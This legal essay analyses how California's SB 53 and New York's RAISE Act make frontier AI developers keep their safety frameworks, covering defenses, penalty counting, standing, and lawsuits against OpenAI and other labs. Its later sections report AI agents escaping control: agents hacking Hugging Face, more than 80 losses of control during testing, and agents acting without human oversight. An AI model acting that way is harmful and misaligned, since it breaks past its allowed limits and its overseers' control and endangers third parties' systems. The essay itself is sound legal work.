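| Skipped one test | It admits that it ran only eleven. **Breaches the adherence duty only.** | It knows that it ran eleven and reports twelve. **Breaches both duties.** |

The developer that sincerely but wrongly reports twelve tests could be in either box of the bottom row. Suppose an outside laboratory sent it a convincing but false report of the twelfth test. The developer breached the adherence duty because the test never took place, but not the false-statement duty, because it had good grounds for its statement. If nobody at the developer had checked whether the laboratory sent a report at all, the statement would be unreasonable and the developer would have breached both duties,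 even though nobody lied.

The exemption is harder to apply when people in a company know different things. A Google spokesperson, for example, seems to have named the wrong model when explaining why the updated Deep Think needed no new evaluations. If the Frontier Safety Framework was Google's statutory framework, this was arguably a statement about compliance. The spokesperson may well have believed it, and Google changed its answer within days, which suggests good faith. But Google's engineers knew which model they had released, and the spokesperson could presumably have asked them. A court might therefore find that the statement was made in good faith but was unreasonable, unless somebody who should have known had given the spokesperson the wrong answer.

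A statement must be false to breach the false-statement duty, even if the speaker intended to lie. An executive who says the twelfth test took place, believing it did not, does not breach the duty if the test did take place.

### When "we believe" is misleading

Developers state many of their conclusions as opinions, such as "we believe our safeguards are sufficient". A sincere opinion can mislead even though it is hard to prove false, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015).

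Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors in documents for a share offering that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug makers, and investors claimed that the statements had misled them. Justice Kagan held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a reasonable reader assumes that the speaker has a suitable basis for the opinion, so the speaker can mislead by leaving out facts that conflict with that assumption.

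If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, for example, investors will expect it to have consulted a lawyer and not to be hiding that the government disagrees. The company does not have to disclose every doubt. Kagan thought it could stay silent about one junior lawyer who disagreed with six senior colleagues. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether Omnicare had left out anything important, including an alleged warning from a lawyer about one of the contracts.

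A court could use the same approach for a developer that believes its safeguards are sufficient:

- If it never tested them, the opinion is misleading, because readers will assume that it did.
- If outside testers got past them in 9 of 50 attempts and the developer mentions only its own successful tests, the opinion is probably misleading.
- If one tester out of seven had doubts and the others examined those doubts and disagreed, the developer can probably leave this out.

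If a developer promises in its framework to judge its safeguards by an outside test, readers who see "we believe our safeguards are sufficient" will assume that the test took place. The developer can avoid misleading them by stating the basis for its opinion, for instance that it relied on internal tests alone.

*Omnicare* is a decision on a federal law about share offerings, and a California court does not have to follow it. But SB 53 bans misleading statements as well as false ones, and an opinion with no basis would rarely be "reasonable under the circumstances". The exemption might sometimes help a developer that left something out for a good reason. If testers had found a way to extract instructions for making a weapon, it would be reasonable not to publish the method, but much less reasonable to write that the safeguards were sufficient without mentioning that anyone had bypassed them.

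### Fair notice

A developer accused of skipping a test can't use the exemption for statements, but it might argue that it had no way to know what the law required. The constitutional guarantee of due process bars the government from penalizing people for breaking a rule that didn't give them fair notice.

In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the company had used a solvent to clean toxic chemicals called PCBs out of old electrical transformers, then distilled the solvent to reuse some of it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that its rules did not allow the distillation and fined the company $25,000. Judge Tatel of the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the EPA's interpretation as permissible but canceled the fine, because a company reading the rules in good faith could not have identified that interpretation with "ascertainable certainty". Even different parts of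 the EPA had disagreed about it.

In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), a unanimous Supreme Court set aside indecency decisions against broadcasters because they had no notice of the policy applied to them when their shows aired. The Federal Communications Commission had tolerated isolated swear words on television until 2004, when it announced that a single one could be indecent. It then applied the new policy to earlier broadcasts, including awards shows. Justice Kennedy wrote that laws must be clear so that people know what they must do and officials have enough guidance not to enforce the law arbitrarily.

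In both cases, the government wrote the rule and surprised a company with its interpretation. Under the adherence duty, the developer wrote most of the rule and can ask its own staff what they meant. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in business regulations that carry civil penalties than in criminal laws. OpenAI's remark that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous suggests that a company can be surprised by its own text, but the government did not cause that surprise.

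The July 2025 version of SB 53 supports this reply. It would have required auditors to report any instance where a protocol was not "stated clearly enough" to determine whether the developer had complied. Legislators evidently saw unclear wording as a fault in the developer's document, although they later dropped the audits.

Fair notice is a better defense when the unclear words are the legislature's. The legislature, not the developer, wrote "comply with" and left unclear which text binds the developer in the 30 days before it must publish an amendment. A developer that finished an evaluation two days late and caused no harm could plausibly argue that the act does not make clear whether a trivial delay is a violation. A court could respond as Tatel did, by adopting the strict reading but imposing no penalty in the first case, which would give later defendants notice.

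The defense could also succeed if officials had misled the developer. For example, New York's new office might issue guidance that an internal test could satisfy a certain kind of promise, and the attorney general might then sue a company that had followed it. That conflict would resemble the disagreement within the EPA.

Kennedy's concern about arbitrary enforcement is harder to answer by pointing out that the developer wrote the framework. If several developers promise "appropriate safeguards", an attorney general could sue only the least popular one. But a developer that chose a vague word to keep its freedom would be asking the court to excuse it because of that vagueness. A judge could guard against arbitrary enforcement more simply by requiring the state to prove that the safeguards were clearly inappropriate.

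### Experts and emergencies

Developers may also say that they followed expert advice, which can be strong evidence under the false-statement duty. A company that repeats an outside laboratory's conclusion will usually have acted reasonably if it gave the laboratory the right model and didn't conceal anything important. Advice from its own staff also helps, but a court may ask whether they had suitable evidence. For example, OpenAI's internal experts confirmed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, although the company had no robust test for it.

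Expert advice is a weaker defence when a developer is accused of breaking a fixed promise than when the framework calls for a judgment. If a framework requires twelve tests, a respected scientist's opinion that eleven were enough does not change that requirement. When the framework calls for a judgment, expert advice helps show that the company's leaders made one and had reasons for it. A developer that relies in its defence on its lawyers' reading of the framework will generally have to give up the privilege that keeps their advice secret.

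California's Civil Code includes the maxim that the law never requires impossibilities, but this defense would rarely excuse a release without a promised test. If a fire closes the only qualified laboratory, the developer can still keep its promise by delaying the release. Courts do not usually treat the extra cost of a delay as impossibility. The defense is better suited to promises to do something by a fixed date or without interruption. A developer that promised to finish an evaluation by June 30 might be excused if an earthquake destroyed the test equipment on June 29.

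A developer that breaks its framework in an emergency may have a more sympathetic case. Suppose criminals are using a flaw in a released model to attack hospitals, and the developer can stop them by replacing the model with a corrected version, but its framework requires two weeks of tests before any release. Few people would want the developer to wait, and a court might well excuse the early release or impose a nominal penalty, but SB 53's framework provisions contain no emergency exception.

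The developer could solve this problem in advance. A framework has to cover how the company responds to critical safety incidents, so that section could allow an urgent release and require the company to complete the missing tests within days. If the company left out such a clause, it could amend its framework and publish the change before releasing the corrected model. A sensible clause would not count a rival's product launch as an emergency.

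### Harm caused by somebody else

New York's act has one provision on defenses that California's lacks, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. Under section 1427(3), nothing in the act prevents a large frontier developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident.

The legislators let developers argue that others caused the harm, but did not promise that the argument would succeed. Suppose a developer skips a promised cybersecurity test, and criminals use the model to shut down a power company. The developer can blame the criminals, the power company's outdated software, or a customer who removed the model's filters, and any of these might be largely responsible for the blackout. But the developer still skipped the test, and the state doesn't have to prove harm to show that it failed to comply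 with its framework.

The provision may still affect the size of the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. If the state argues that the blackout made the breach severe, the developer can reply that the test would not have prevented the blackout. The developer could also make this argument if victims sued under other laws, such as negligence, because the RAISE Act leaves duties under those laws in place.

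In their September 2025 letter, California's trade groups asked the legislature for something stronger, a clear statement that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. The bill did not change after that. SB 53 doesn't forbid a developer from arguing that somebody else caused a disaster, but the argument would have the same weakness as in New York.

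### Free-speech objections

Companies have also argued that laws forcing them to publish information violate the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. But a district court refused xAI's request to block another California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. xAI appealed, and the state has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

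Neither case was about SB 53. Even if a court accepted a similar objection to the duty to publish a framework, the developer would need another argument to excuse skipping a safety test, because testing is conduct rather than speech.

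## Who can enforce the duty, and what a violation costs

A large developer that departs from its framework without a good defense can owe California up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for that penalty, but other officials, and sometimes private organizations, can probably sue over the same violation under an older California statute that covers almost any illegal business practice.

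### The penalties

In section 22757.15, the California Legislature set the same maximum penalty for a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident and a failure to comply with the framework. The attorney general has to seek the penalty in court.

Under New York's RAISE Act, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The state's attorney general brings the case, and private individuals have no right to sue under the act. The version legislators first passed, in June 2025, set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million.

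These sums are small for the companies involved. The adherence duty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of them. Suppose a developer would lose $20 million in sales by delaying a release for a month to finish a promised biosecurity test. If it cared only about a single penalty, it would skip the test even if it knew the state would find out. By comparison, the European Commission can fine a developer with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million.

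A developer would also have to consider bad publicity and the emails a lawsuit might reveal. But the penalty alone would worry a large company only if the state could count many violations.

### One missing filter, sixty days

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a filter for dangerous biology questions on every public model. On March 1, an engineer switches off the filter on one model during maintenance, and nobody switches it back on until April 30, 60 days later. SB 53 limits the penalty "per violation" but doesn't define a violation, so the maximum total penalty depends on how many violations a court counts.

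| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole period as one failure | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each monthly filter check that the developer promised and missed | 2 | $2 million | $4 million |
| Each day without the filter | 60 | $60 million | $178 million |

The New York figures assume that the $3 million maximum applies to every violation after the first. If it applies only after a court has found a violation, the maximum penalty for the 60 days in New York would also be $60 million.

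The text of SB 53 favors counting a violation that lasts many days as a single violation. California's AI Transparency Act, in the chapter of the code just before SB 53's, sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and treats each day as a separate one. The legislators who wrote SB 53 could have copied that rule but didn't. They also made the amount depend on severity, so a judge can impose a larger penalty for 60 days than for one without counting more violations.

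The attorney general could reply that the act, as reproduced by AGORA, tells courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. Treating the whole period as one violation has a real weakness, because a developer that has already incurred the maximum penalty would face no further penalty for leaving the filter off for another month.

California courts have no fixed formula for counting violations when a statute doesn't specify one. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about deceptive encyclopedia salesmen, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each customer misled, however many lies the customer heard. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court counted individual communications, such as brochures, and upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

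However, the maximum penalty in those cases was $2,500 per violation, and SB 53's is $1 million. If users sent the unfiltered model a million biology questions and each counted as a violation, the maximum would be $1 trillion. Legislators who set such a high limit presumably expected courts to count few violations.

The constitution also limits how far penalties can accumulate. In *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), a statute required a landlord who had cut off a tenant's utilities to pay $100 for every day they stayed off, for a total of $17,300. The California Supreme Court found this excessive, partly because the penalty could grow without limit and the judge had no power to reduce it. A judge applying SB 53 can choose a low amount for each violation, so counting each day as a separate violation would not automatically be unconstitutional, but the total would still have to be proportionate.

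A sensible court would probably count each time the developer failed to do what it promised. If the developer promised to test before each release, each untested release would be a violation, and if it promised to check the filter monthly, each missed check would be one. A promise to keep the filter running applies continuously, so one uninterrupted failure on one model looks like one violation. If the filter was missing from three models, the state could reasonably argue for three violations.

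Other conduct during the 60 days could be an additional violation. Suppose an executive learned of the problem on March 20 and published a system card on April 10 saying that the filter was running. That statement would separately violate the duty not to make false statements. If she instead kept quiet and left the filter off to avoid disrupting a product launch, the state could argue that she had committed a second violation of the framework, though a judge might just treat her decision as making the first one more severe.

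### Orders to follow the framework

A penalty punishes a developer for what it did, while an injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. SB 53's chapter on frontier developers does not authorize injunctions, but the act's whistleblower provisions do, so an employee can ask a court to stop a developer from retaliating. A developer could therefore argue that the legislators deliberately left injunctions out of framework enforcement.

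California's attorney general can get around this gap through the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which authorizes injunctions against illegal business practices. New York's attorney general has a similar power under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which covers businesses that commit repeated or persistent illegal acts. She could use it without relying on any injunction power in the RAISE Act, but a single skipped test might not count as repeated or persistent.

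An injunction that simply ordered the developer to follow its framework might achieve little, because the developer could amend the framework the next day and remove the promise. A judge could avoid this by writing the specific promise, such as running a particular test, into the order, so that the developer would need the court's permission to stop. The developer would then have less freedom over that promise than SB 53 normally allows, and it would no doubt object that the legislature never required the test. The state's best answer would be that the order is a temporary remedy for a proven violation.

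### Borrowing another law's violation

The UCL bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". Because the ban covers "unlawful" acts, a plaintiff can sue over a violation of almost any other law as unfair competition, which lawyers call borrowing. If a developer violates SB 53 by skipping a promised test, a plaintiff could try to borrow that violation and ask for an injunction. One skipped test could be enough, because the UCL covers a single "act" as well as a practice.

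SB 53 gives only the attorney general a right to sue, which is the obvious objection to a private suit under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The California Supreme Court rejected a similar objection in *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), where a private company accused a supermarket chain of selling cigarettes to minors. The chain argued that the criminal law against such sales gave private parties no right to sue, and that officials enforced the state's other tobacco rules. The court let the case proceed because the company was suing under the UCL and did not need a right to sue under the tobacco laws.

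In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), customers sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), borrowing the disclosure requirements of the federal Truth in Savings Act. They alleged that the bank had failed to disclose fee changes as the act required. Congress had repealed the provision that let customers sue under the act itself, and the bank argued that the UCL claim would revive it. The California Supreme Court disagreed because Congress had left states free to make consistent laws, and the UCL offers different and more limited remedies.

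In *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), the California Supreme Court explained that another statute blocks a claim under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) only if it actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. The lack of a private right to sue under that statute isn't enough. Yanting Zhang had sued her insurer over its handling of a fire claim and its advertising. The court had decided in 1988 that private parties could not sue under California's statute on unfair insurance practices, and it would not let them get around that decision by borrowing the same violation for a UCL claim. But Zhang also accused the insurer of false advertising, which was illegal independently of that statute, so her suit could continue.

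SB 53 probably doesn't meet that test. The legislature provided that the penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". The word "only" limits who can recover "a civil penalty described in this section", and the provision does not mention injunctions or other statutes. Elsewhere in the act, the legislature wrote that the act's duties are cumulative with those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", which in 2025 included the UCL.

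California's legislators have used much stronger language than SB 53's when they wanted to stop plaintiffs from using a violation of one law as the basis for a suit under another. The California Consumer Privacy Act provides that nothing in it can serve as "the basis for a private right of action under any other law", but SB 53 has no such provision.

A developer's best reply is that a single enforcer makes sense for this kind of law because frameworks are technical and often ambiguous, and different plaintiffs might persuade different judges to read the same sentence differently. The developer could add that the clause preserving existing remedies was meant for people who already had a claim, such as accident victims, not to create new lawsuits over frameworks. These policy arguments are reasonable, but accepting them would require a court to read "only" as covering more than the penalty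 it describes. No court appears to have decided the question.

Private plaintiffs have a harder time suing under New York law. In *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013), the state's highest court held that customers could not use its consumer protection statute to sue over a violation of another law that gave them no right to sue. They would have had to show that the company deceived them. A New Yorker could therefore sue a developer that lied to customers about its tests, but probably not one that openly skipped them.

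### Who has standing

District attorneys and some city attorneys can sue under the UCL for an injunction and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, without showing that anyone lost money. San Francisco's city attorney could therefore bring a case against OpenAI or Anthropic, both headquartered there. SB 53 displaces city and county rules on catastrophic risk adopted since 2025, but a city attorney suing under the UCL enforces state law.

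Private plaintiffs have to prove more. When Stop Youth Addiction sued, anyone could bring a UCL case on behalf of the public, and Stop Youth Addiction did not claim that the cigarette sales had harmed it. In 2004, California's voters approved Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to show standing, meaning that they suffered an injury and lost money or property as a result of the illegal conduct.

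Most people could not meet it over a skipped safety test, because exposure to a slightly higher risk of catastrophe does not cost them money. Some plaintiffs would have a better chance:

- **A paying customer** could say that she would not have subscribed if she had known about the skipped test. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), people who bought locks wrongly labeled "Made in U.S.A." had standing on similar reasoning. But she would have to show that she relied on the developer's promise, and few subscribers read frameworks.
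- **A company that an AI agent hacked** could point to the cost of repairing its systems. It would have to link the attack to a broken promise, for example one to test dangerous models only in a sealed environment.
- **A rival developer** that delayed its own release to finish its tests might argue that it lost customers to the company that skipped them. It would need evidence that the customers left for that reason.
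- **An advocacy group** could argue that it had to spend money responding to the violation.

Suits by organizations became easier to bring in 2023, when the California Supreme Court decided *California Medical Association v. Aetna*. The association said its staff had spent time helping doctors respond to Aetna's policy on referrals. The court accepted that an organization can have standing if it diverts resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, though money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count.

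A watchdog such as the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, might try to use this rule. If it had set aside a planned project so that its staff could warn users about that release, the staff costs might give it standing. Its ordinary monitoring of developers would be a weaker basis, because it would have paid for that work anyway.

Even a successful private plaintiff would win little money. Under the UCL, private plaintiffs can get injunctions and the return of money the defendant took from them, but not damages or penalties. A plaintiff who bases a UCL claim on SB 53 must also prove that the developer violated SB 53, so every dispute about what a framework means would come up again in the UCL case.

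### The attorney general's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation under the UCL in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state blames the attack on inadequate safeguards and says OpenAI misled people about how carefully it tested its models.

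The complaint's caption cites the UCL and section 3494 of California's Civil Code, which concerns public nuisances. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53. Two reports on the suit, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) and *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), describe the same two legal theories and no separate claim under SB 53. The UCL claim could still borrow from SB 53, because a plaintiff can name the borrowed law in the detailed UCL count instead of the caption.

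The attorney general comes closest to invoking the adherence duty when he alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". In the introduction, this allegation supports a claim of deception. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and the state says those assurances were misleading because OpenAI did not follow its own policies.

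For an SB 53 claim, the state would have to identify a specific promise that OpenAI broke. That promise would have to appear in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published less than two months before the attack, and not just in an internal policy. The state would not have to show that OpenAI misled anyone.

According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A loss of control is not automatically a violation of the UCL or SB 53. The state would have to connect each incident to something illegal, such as a missing safeguard that the framework had promised. If a court counted 80 violations, the maximum penalty would be $200,000 under the UCL and $80 million under SB 53. A court might also count UCL violations by the number of people who received a misleading statement, which could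 produce a much larger total.

The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise, so a developer whose framework promised almost nothing could face the same claim. In California, a public nuisance is, roughly, something that harms health or interferes with the use of property and affects a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure and institutions as well as the public. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change those practices and give up any profits from them.

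Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance law extends. In California, three companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million over lead paint in old homes, after an appeals court upheld much of a nuisance ruling against them. Two years later, the Oklahoma Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, reasoning that the law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. The state's case against OpenAI is a little closer to a traditional nuisance, such as factory fumes drifting over neighbors, because it concerns what happened during OpenAI's own testing.

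The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is accurate, the attorney general got much less from the subpoenas than he needed to establish what OpenAI had done. Now that he has sued, he can also demand evidence through discovery, and a judge can decide what OpenAI must hand over.

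OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. Johnson (2026) gives some support for the first point in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, noting that organizations such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions, to control the models they test. That might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal, but it would not help much against a claim that OpenAI described them inaccurately, or against an adherence claim, which is judged by the developer's own text.

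In August, three months before the suit, OpenAI urged California to amend SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The amended law would require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Under a law like that, the state could sue a developer for failing to monitor a model even if the developer had never promised to.

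### The advocacy groups' case

Four days before the state sued, four nonprofits filed a broader case in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI as the other plaintiffs. Its caption cites only the UCL. The opening allegations concern the danger of the technology, the companies' own warnings about it and a series of incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. None of these allegations mentions SB 53 or a developer breaking its framework.

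The advocacy groups argue that the companies broke California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) because their AI systems endanger people's health and disrupt the use of computers and other property (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). That argument resembles California's definition of a nuisance, and a plaintiff could base a UCL claim on a nuisance, as on any other violation of law.

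The nonprofits are asking the court for two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one they had on the day of the complaint. The other would bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

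A claim that a developer broke its own framework could hardly justify orders this broad. If a developer skipped one of the twelve tests it promised, a court would naturally order it to run that test. The groups want to stop companies from building more capable models even if those companies follow their frameworks.

Under *Zhang*, a law blocks a UCL claim only if it clearly permits the conduct, and not banning something doesn't count as permitting it. The developers would therefore have difficulty arguing that SB 53 permits what they are doing because it regulates how companies manage the risks of frontier models and does not ban the models. SB 53 also preserves duties under other laws. Complying with a framework is therefore unlikely to protect a developer from every other kind of lawsuit.

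The parties will probably dispute standing early. Swenson reports that the groups told the court they had diverted resources from other planned work to deal with harms the models could cause. Under the *Aetna* decision, this could be enough for standing, but the developers can ask what work each group gave up, and whether opposing advanced AI was already part of its mission. They can also ask whether the groups diverted resources because of something illegal or because of AI progress in general.

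The remedy is a larger obstacle, because California judges can decline to grant a UCL injunction that would draw them into complicated economic policy questions better suited to a legislature or regulator. An appeals court did this in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a dispute about how health plans pay doctors and hospitals. A judge asked to freeze frontier AI development would have to decide what makes one model more capable than another, then supervise five of the world's largest developers for years. An order to run a test that a developer had already promised to run would be far easier to write and enforce.

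### Federal preemption

Congress could still override the state laws, and by its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. When the idea came up again that November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order does not repeal a state statute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, but it has no mandatory timeline or sanctions, according to EconoTimes. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major plans to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's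 *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws.
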